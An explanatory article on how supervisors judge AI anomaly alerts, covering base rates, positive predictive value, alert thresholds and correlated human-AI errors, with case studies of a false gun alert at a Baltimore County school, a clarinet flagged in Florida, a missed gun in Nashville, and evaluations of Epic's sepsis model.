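# Human judgement and AI anomaly alerts: how supervisors tell real problems from false positives

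## Why most alerts about rare problems are false

An anomaly alert is a message that an automated system has found something outside the pattern or limit it treats as normal. Hospitals use such systems to monitor patients' vital signs, railways use them for wheel bearings, factories for machines, and security teams for computer networks. Some are artificial intelligence (AI) models that have learned from past data what normal looks like. Others apply a fixed rule, such as a temperature limit chosen by an engineer. The alert usually goes to a person, who must decide whether the problem is real and what to do about it. That person is often a line supervisor, someone in direct charge of the work or place where the alert arises, but it can also be a nurse, a security analyst or a caseworker.

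When a problem is rare, most of the alerts supervisors receive are false, mainly because normal cases far outnumber real problems. Even a small error rate on the normal cases produces more alerts than the real problems do. Bad engineering can raise the share of false alerts further.

### How a detector picks what to flag

A learned detector needs a description of what is normal, a way to score each new case against it, and a threshold score above which it raises an alert. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), on employees who misuse their access to computer systems, describes a common design. The researchers train a model to reproduce the records it receives, using only records of harmless behaviour. The model reproduces familiar records well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as an anomaly score.

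Factories use simpler statistics for the same purpose. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, describes a system that tests each finished transmission in several phases. For each phase, the system measures how far a test statistic lies from its control limit and divides that distance by the limit so that no phase dominates. It adds up the results to score each unit and lists the serial numbers that someone still has to examine more closely.

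The alert threshold largely determines how many false alarms there will be. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tried thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles of scores from normal operation. About 5% and 1% of normal cases, respectively, will therefore exceed the threshold, as long as future operation resembles the data used to set it. A ship track that is routine in one context may be strange in another, so *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) gives each context its own threshold, five standard deviations above that context's average error.

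None of these scores measures harm. A machine that has just been serviced may produce readings nobody has seen before and still be working properly. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of scoring methods, distinguishes several meanings of "anomaly" (an event that is rare, far from the others, or different from what a model of normal predicts) and concludes that none of them is enough to identify suspicious events across different fields.

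Fixed rules have the same weakness. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre and found that 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had an acceptable explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that an organisation keeps because older systems depend on it.

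A detector is also limited to the data people feed it. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, 4 were undetectable from the network alerts. A supervisor's main advantage is having information the detector lacks. A shift leader may know that a technician bumped a sensor this morning, or may smell burning oil beside a machine whose readings look fine.

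### The outcomes and the rates

Each case that a detector checks ends in one of four ways:

- a true alert, where the system flags a real problem;
- a false positive, or false alarm, where it raises an alert and there is no real problem;
- a miss, or false negative, where a real problem raises no alert;
- a correct silence, where nothing is wrong and no alert sounds.

Some security analysts count benign triggers separately from false positives. Under the definition above, they are also false positives, because whoever checks them finds no problem.

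Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all checked cases that have a real problem. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are real problems.

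Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is a proportion of problems, and engineers can measure it by running a detector on known faults. PPV is a proportion of alerts, and it is the figure a supervisor needs with an alert on the screen. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula that connects them, which in the terms used above is:

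PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top line is the share of all cases that become true alerts. The bottom line adds the share that become false ones.

### One shift in a factory

Suppose a monitoring system checks 10,000 readings in a shift and 10 of them come from real faults, a base rate of 0.1%. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 faults. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 normal readings. The supervisor receives about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real, is therefore about 4.3%.

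Most buyers reading the detector's specification would not expect most of its alerts to be false, because it classifies 98% of readings correctly. But overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when problems are rare, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right on 99.9% of the same readings.

Halving the false-positive rate to 1% while keeping the same sensitivity would be a difficult engineering task. It would cut the false alerts to about 100 and raise the PPV to 8.3%, which still leaves about eleven false alerts for each real one. For half the alerts to be real, the system could produce only 9 false alerts in the shift, a false-positive rate of 0.09%. As a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate has to fall to about the base rate before an alert is as likely to be real as false.

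The same calculation in odds shows how informative an alert is. Before the alert, the odds that a given reading comes from a fault are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A faulty reading is 45 times as likely to trigger an alert as a normal one (90% divided by 2%), so the alert multiplies the odds by 45, to about 1 to 22. The alert provides a lot of information, but faults are so rare that most alerts are still false.

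### The base-rate argument

A detector's alerts are more likely to be correct where faults are common. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide for makers of medical tests, works through a test with 90% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when only 5% have it, the share falls to 19%. This share, the test's PPV, is therefore a poor guide to how the same test will perform in a different setting. A supplier's figures from a trial with many faults will make a detector look better than it would where faults are rarer.

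People tend to neglect how rare a problem is when they judge a single result, a habit known as the base-rate fallacy. The best-known statement of the problem for automated alerts is a computer security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that surprised even Axelsson.

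He then imagines a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a PPV of 66%. If it caught 70% of intrusions instead, the PPV would fall only to about 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the PPV would fall to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector far more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

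His figures for the installation were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but later measurements suggest the problem is, if anything, worse. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were associated with successful attacks. Another 27% concerned real attempts that failed. Even with those included, benign triggers outnumbered attacks. The study covered only one organisation, which had an unusually open network.

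Better detectors have eased the problem less than one might expect. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception near 1 in 1,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists Axelsson's constraint as a primary cause of analyst overload. The argument applies to any field where problems are rare, and *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies it to cameras used to detect structural damage.

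### Moving the threshold

An operator who is tired of false alerts can raise the threshold without buying a new detector. Fewer normal readings will cross it, and so will fewer faulty ones. Lowering it has the opposite effect. For the factory, the alternatives might look like this (the rates for the moved thresholds are invented, but their direction is not):

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Faults missed per shift | False alerts per shift | PPV |
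|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 95% | 6% | 0.5 | about 600 | 1.6% |
| Original threshold | 90% | 2% | 1 | about 200 | 4.3% |
| Higher threshold | 70% | 0.5% | 3 | about 50 | 12.3% |

Monaghan and colleagues give a real example from prostate cancer, where doctors can use a blood marker, adjusted for prostate size, to decide which men should have a biopsy. In a group of 2,162 men, 499 of whom had significant cancer, a cutoff of 0.08 caught 98% of the cancers, missing 10, but wrongly flagged 1,400 men without significant cancer. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 roughly halved the false positives, to a little over 700, but reduced sensitivity to 72%, missing about 140 cancers. Lowering it to 0.05 missed only about two cancers but flagged 97% of the men without significant cancer. At the 0.08 cutoff, 26% of the men flagged had significant cancer (the PPV), compared with 23% of the whole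 group, so a positive result alone barely changed the probability that a man had it.

The right alert threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alerts cause, and on how many alerts the staff can check. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) sets the threshold from the number of alerts the team can review in a day.

### Adding a supervisor

Suppose a supervisor reviews all 209 alerts from the factory detector at its original setting, and correctly judges 95% of the true alerts and 95% of the false ones. On average, the supervisor confirms 8.55 of the 9 true alerts and wrongly confirms about 10 of the roughly 200 false ones. That makes about 18.5 confirmed alerts, with a PPV of about 46%, up from 4.3% before the review.

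That tenfold improvement comes from a reviewer who is good but not infallible. The supervisor's confirmation multiplies the odds of a real fault by another 19 (95% divided by 5%).

The supervisor's check slightly reduces the share of faults that anyone acts on, from 90% to 85.5%. The detector had already missed one of the ten faults in the shift, which a supervisor who looks only at alerts cannot find, and the supervisor dismisses another 0.45 of a fault on average. This loss is unavoidable when both checks must be positive before anyone acts. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement the AND rule, and notes that it usually raises PPV but can never raise sensitivity above that of a single test.

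### When both make the same mistakes

The 46% figure assumes that the supervisor's and the detector's errors are independent, given the true state of the equipment. This means that, for equipment in the same state, the supervisor is no more likely to get a reading wrong when the detector has got it wrong.

There is good reason to doubt this, because the 200 false alerts are the normal readings that look most like faults to the detector, and a supervisor who looks at the same chart may well agree. Suppose the supervisor still misjudges only 5% of normal readings overall but misjudges 20% of those the detector has flagged. The supervisor then accepts about 40 false alerts instead of 10, and the PPV drops from 46% to about 18%. A correlation of only about 0.1 between the detector's errors and the supervisor's is enough to cause this drop, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

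Repeat medical tests show how far off a calculation can be when it assumes independent errors. Fanshawe and colleagues reanalysed the records of 1,309 patients who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, a second test of the same quality would have been positive for about 13 of those 129, but it was positive for 63. Of the patients with two positive results, 11% had cancer, compared with the roughly 39% expected if errors were independent.

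Repeating the test did not reduce misses either. If the two tests' errors had been independent, referring everyone who was positive on either test should have caught 99% of cancers. It would have caught 90%, the same as one test, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. The 90% figure is uncertain because the data include only ten cancers, but the count of false positives is much more reliable.

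Human and AI errors overlap, though less than the errors from giving the same test twice, which is close to the worst case. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on questions that involved checking facts and spotting unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.41 between their errors. Two AI models' errors had a higher correlation, 0.60, so a person still gave a more independent second opinion than another model did. The researchers chose the questions because both people and models found them hard, and the figure may not apply to machine readings. Even so, 0.41 is well above the correlation of 0.1 that caused the problem in the factory.

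Showing people the machine's answer may make them more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. In that work, when the model was wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups who had seen the model's candidate answers with short reasons. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference. People who receive an alert are in much the same position, since they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

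*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models were also positively correlated in forecasting, and that instructing a model to argue against the human view or draw on different information did not reliably remove the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of the harm, which is that people treat the AI's opinion as new evidence when much of it comes from information they already had. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the narrower the range of AI ability within which the two together do better than either alone.

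Correlation has one benefit. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive than usual among cases the first has flagged. Our factory supervisor might therefore recognise more than 95% of the true alerts, and detection would fall by less than the calculation suggests. But the second test is also less sensitive among cases the first has passed, so if the same supervisor looked for faults the AI had missed, they would find fewer than their general skill would suggest.

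The two checks are most plausibly independent when they rely on different kinds of evidence. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* gives the example of a tumour that a vet examines by hand, by imaging and under a microscope. Similarly, a factory supervisor could put a hand near the bearing or ask the operator what changed, instead of studying the graph that set off the alert.

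### Ignoring alerts and trusting them too much

The calculation also assumed that the supervisor stays 95% accurate throughout the shift, but people's accuracy varies. Alert fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after exposure to many, especially false ones. Automation bias is the opposite error, accepting a system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. A fatigued supervisor dismisses the 9 real faults along with the 200 false alerts, while an over-trusting one stops machines that have nothing wrong with them, or never inspects the machine with the tenth fault because no alert sounded. It is easy to trust silence because it is correct more than 99.9% of the time in the factory, but faults are so rare that it would be nearly as accurate with the detector switched off. Axelsson thought a low PPV would soon lead computer security officers to ignore every alarm,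 even when they had time to investigate them all. He had to rely on research on industrial plants, but experiments have since tested how people respond to false alarms. The same person can also make both errors. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who write rules to suppress whole classes of alerts and then rely too heavily on the software's own severity scores to choose among the rest.

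## A school gun alert that was cancelled but still brought armed police

In the factory example, one supervisor decided whether anyone acted. Many real alerts go to several people at once, and one person's correct decision does not necessarily stop the others. On 20 October 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, an AI system mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. School safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Armed police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen.

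### Who could cancel the alert, and who only received it

The system came from Omnilert, which sells software trained to spot guns in video from ordinary security cameras. Baltimore County's school district introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by the spring of 2024. It monitors video from at least 7,000 cameras under a three-year contract worth $2.6 million.

Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the Kenwood image before forwarding it to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the rest of the procedure. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety immediately review each alert and either validate it and notify the county police, or cancel it, after which nobody is supposed to do anything more.

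Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, counted 15 people who received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police department, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. Three people decided to cancel the alert, so at least 12 of the 15 had no part in that decision. They had only learned that someone at a school might be holding a gun, and it is difficult to do nothing after learning that.

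### From the alert to the search

At 7:04 p.m. Allen was outside the school with friends, waiting for a ride home after football practice, when Omnilert's software flagged the object in his hand. The company's monitoring team, the first people to check the alert, mistakenly verified the image. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the team did so because it "closely resembled a gun being held", and sent it to the district within seconds, along with a short video and the camera's location.

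Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert. They saw no weapon and cancelled it.

At 7:06 three reviewers concluded that there was no weapon. The principal did not notice that the alert had been cancelled, and at 7:17 reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer reached Kenwood at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

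Allen said about eight police cars pulled up. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile for CNN, quotes an interview in which he said, "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him, and found a bag of Doritos.

The officers then showed Allen the image, which he thought looked like a bag of chips and nothing else. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several officers studying it together and concluding that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. They had just searched Allen, so their opinion is weak evidence of what they would have thought on the way to the school. Omnilert's spokesperson maintained that most people would still see a gun, even knowing it was not one, but the company declined to release the image,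 citing its privacy policy.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The principal had opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in on the student's hand. The inspector general found that doing this could lead someone to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said they noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

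A better screen might have prevented this mistake, but cancelling the alert closed it only in Omnilert's software. It could not stop a principal from contacting an officer, or an officer from calling a precinct. The police were in a good position to know the alert had been cancelled, since one of the three people who cancelled it worked with their department and ten of its staff had received the original notification. Nothing in the district's timeline indicates that anyone between the principal and the arriving officers asked whether the alert was still active. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once law enforcement becomes involved.

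On paper, the district followed what the previous section called an AND rule, under which police come only if the detector and the safety office both conclude that there is a gun. But the alert also went to other people, and police would come if any of them believed it and called. The safety office's review could keep false alerts from the police only if every call went through that office.

With enough alerts, even very careful recipients will eventually make this mistake. Suppose the system sends 3,000 false alerts, each to 12 people who have no role in reviewing it, and each person overlooks a cancellation and calls the police just once in 10,000 alerts. That would still produce between three and four police responses to cancelled alerts. (These rates are invented, but the district has received thousands of alerts.)

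The principal's decision is easy to understand, because staying silent about what looks like a gun may allow a shooting, while the worst a person expects from calling the police unnecessarily is a frightening few minutes. The principal did not know the safety office's conclusion, but could have learned it in a quick conversation with that office.

It is also unclear whether the principal knew that the safety office was supposed to decide. Officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the district switched the system on, but the inspector general could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. The district's spokesperson initially said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer.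 By Thursday, three days after the incident, the spokesperson said that administrators should work directly with central security staff. This change suggests that the district's press office was itself unsure of the procedure at first, and a principal looking at a possible gun on a phone could easily have been unsure too.

### What a 90% score meant

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts sent since 2023 required the district to notify the police, which is unsurprising because guns at schools are rare. This figure is close to the system's positive predictive value (PPV), but not quite the same, because an alert could correctly detect a gun that needs no response, such as a police officer's visible pistol.

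*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), from the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that the alert the school received gave a 90% probability of a gun on campus. Taken literally, that means nine out of ten such alerts would be real.

The two figures can be reconciled. Alerts with a score of 90% might be unusual and much more reliable than the rest. More plausibly, the score measured how closely the image resembled the guns in the software's training data, rather than the chance that a student at Kenwood had a gun that evening. A principal could not have told from the number alone which explanation was right. The district's past alerts would have been a better guide, and the district could have told recipients how few of those alerts had needed the police.

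### The dispute over racial bias

Allen is Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour more than others. The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the chip bag itself. Omnilert had blamed the way Allen held the bag, but also the lighting and the bag's colouring.

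Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected the finding. He told reporters he was sceptical of using the technology on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and doubted that a white woman walking her dog on the school grounds would have set off a false alert.

The inspector general's reasoning does not settle the matter, because software that never records anyone's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if its training images included few dark-skinned people or if the cameras capture dark skin poorly in the evening. To find out, investigators would have to compare how often the system wrongly flags students of different races. The reasons that the Banner and WMAR-2 News reported include no such comparison. There is also no public evidence that the error rates differ, and one false alert cannot establish that they do.

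Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if Allen and his teammates had been white. Examining the software cannot answer that question, because it is about the principal's decision after the alert.

### The district's defence and what it changed

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert and have people check it. Omnilert called the alert a false positive and said the process had worked as intended. That is a reasonable defence of the software and the safety office, since the design allows for some false alerts and three reviewers caught this one quickly. But it poorly describes the whole arrangement, which also includes the people who receive alerts and the police who respond to them.

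Within about a week, the district announced retraining. Administrators with concerns would now contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools directly, and the police would remind resource officers of their after-hours procedures. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief who had demanded a review, praised the response and said officials had shown him cases where Omnilert helped prevent harm. The district did not publish details of those cases in its statement.

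The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. He or she also recommended training twice a year for senior school staff and police. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Unlike retraining and reminders, a shorter list of recipients would help even if people forget the procedure when they believe a student may be armed.

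Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, installed Omnilert in its schools in the same year but already limited alerts to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," said Jason Stoddard, the district's director of school safety and security. Instead, his team usually sends principals a picture and asks who the student is.

Stoddard said his district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting the parents of students who had been playing with toy weapons. Those alerts would count as false under the definition used here, because there was no real danger. With his arrangement, if the security team wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun, nobody at the school will have seen the image, so nobody there can object. Baltimore County's spokesperson would not compare the two protocols but pointed out that her district serves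 far more students.

### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other current and former students whom police had detained with him sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials. Their lawyers set out the claims in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. They allege that police stopped and searched the students unlawfully, that Omnilert was negligent, and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts but had no adequate procedures to keep one from bringing an armed response. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

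The complaint also alleges that, more than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to the county police. If so, the screenshot made the mistake harder to catch, because it could not update to show the cancellation as a live alert can. The principal's statement that they tried to contact safety staff may bear on the allegation that they did not check, but the published account does not make clear whether they tried before or after reporting to the officer.

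The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detector, or anything similar, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

### A clarinet that reviewers took for a rifle

Seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, human reviewers failed to catch a false gun alert. On 9 December 2025, a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student holding a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) describes a boy in camouflage and a tactical vest, holding an object "in the position of a shouldered rifle". He was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

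ZeroEyes employs people with military or police experience to review images before it sends an alert. They approved this one, the school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms for a gunman. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) quotes Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union on why reviewers make mistakes. He argued that they will lean towards calling an object a weapon if a computer has flagged it as a gun and warned them that seconds may matter.

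The reviewers were also judging the same image that the software had misclassified, so their errors were unlikely to be independent of the software's. School staff could have drawn on other evidence. They knew it was a dress-up day, and some presumably knew that the boy played in the band.

ZeroEyes denied that it had made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said that sending police was better than not sending them, and that school and police leaders want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". This amounts to setting a low threshold for the human reviewer as well as the software. That is defensible when people could die if a real gun is missed, but a reviewer who forwards every doubtful image will remove only the obvious errors. It also sends armed officers into schools to look for attackers who do not exist. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of that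 danger and of "alarm fatigue".

The correction reached police more effectively in Oviedo than at Kenwood. Dispatchers in Oviedo rechecked the image during the search and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, so he knew he might be looking for a clarinet when he found the student in the band room. At Kenwood, before any officer set out, reviewers had correctly concluded that there was no gun, but the officers still arrived expecting one.

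### A real gun that raised no alert

Omnilert had missed a real gun nine months before the Kenwood incident. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria and then killed himself. Musa reported for CNN, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, that the district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's software. The software raised no alert before the shooting, so human reviewers had nothing to confirm or cancel.

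The district said that the student was too far from the cameras. Omnilert said that the gun was never visible to its software, so the software had not malfunctioned. In a later statement to WPLN News (*He survived the Antioch High shooting*), the company said that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including just one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at a different part of the room. The same camera did trigger an alert later, when police arrived with their guns drawn. Antonyous Henin, a student wounded by the gunman, is suing Omnilert, and his lawyer considers the lack of an alert during the shooting a failure of the product.

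Omnilert's explanation may be accurate, but a gun that the camera cannot see is still a miss for the school. Marlow told CNN that attackers often hide a weapon until shortly before they use it, so sensitivity measured on guns in plain view will overstate the share of armed students that a system catches. Because the cameras cannot see into a backpack, staff who treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nobody is armed would be showing automation bias.

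The shooting also helps explain why a principal or a reviewer might prefer to call the police about a doubtful image. Nashville's district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second company's weapon detectors in its middle and high schools. The extra coverage should catch some guns the old arrangement would have missed, but it will also give staff more false alerts to check.

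## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff check automated alerts on every shift. They have an advantage over someone judging an image from a school camera because they can usually examine the patient in person. Many of the alerts warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, put sepsis at about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide.

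Antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner they begin. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs of sepsis are vague, and other conditions produce them too. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* lists heart failure, bleeding in the gut, a blood clot in the lungs and alcohol withdrawal among these conditions. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

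### From a score to a pop-up

The most widely used sepsis alert in the United States comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on information in the record such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

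Each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears and who receives it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston hospitals where the alert interrupts doctors and nurses only when they open the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once, so some hospitals send the alert to nurses, who open charts more often.

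Epic released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. The first is a fixed formula that weights each piece of information and adds up the results. The second combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own patient records. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

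### The first version at Michigan

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* describes a 2021 study that the researchers called the first independent test of the model. A University of Michigan team examined 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were real, was 12%.

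Even the correct alerts were mostly for patients who received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and only 183 of them did not receive timely antibiotics. An alert was most likely to help those 183 patients, but the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, about 38 for each of them.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said such a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would certainly have reduced the false alerts, but it would not have caught any of the missed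 cases, which were already two-thirds of the total, and would probably have added to them.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes. A member of the research team said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

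Michigan had already paused the alerts once before the study appeared. It did so in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and other hospitals in the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals together had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day (1,363 compared with 953). The share of patients with an alert on a given day had risen from 9% to 21%.

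The researchers applied the same threshold throughout, so the patients must have changed. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Nobody checked how many of the extra alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections. The nurses had complained about their workload, and pausing the system solved that problem but also stopped any useful warnings it was still giving.

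### Alerts that followed the doctors

An alert adds very little if a doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. The first version was prone to such alerts because its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise when a doctor already suspected an infection and had ordered them.

Researchers at Michigan tested how much this mattered, using records of 77,000 adults. They measured accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The first version had an AUROC of 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before anyone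 had ordered a blood culture.

In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues found 2,253 emergency visits in which the patient had sepsis and the first version raised an alert. Half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Staff could see the alerts, and some may have acted sooner because of them, but an alert that appears just as the illness begins leaves little opportunity for that.

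A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees the patient's sepsis score jump may also take the jump as independent confirmation of her suspicion, even though her own order caused part of it.

### The second version at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four American health systems. Each had tuned the model on its own past patients. About 3.3% of the encounters involved sepsis. The second version did better than the first at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

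To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | PPV per encounter | Alerts to evaluate per sepsis case within 4 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 | 3.4 hours |
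| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 | 3.2 hours |

The thresholds range from 14 to 37, so a patient with a score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other sites. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, so the same score may not indicate the same risk at different sites. A hospital that used another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients with sepsis.

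MetroHealth had the best AUROC but only the third-best PPV. Oregon's model was worse at ranking patients, but sepsis was more than three times as common there, and a higher base rate raises the PPV. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is a poor guide to how many false alerts a nurse will receive.

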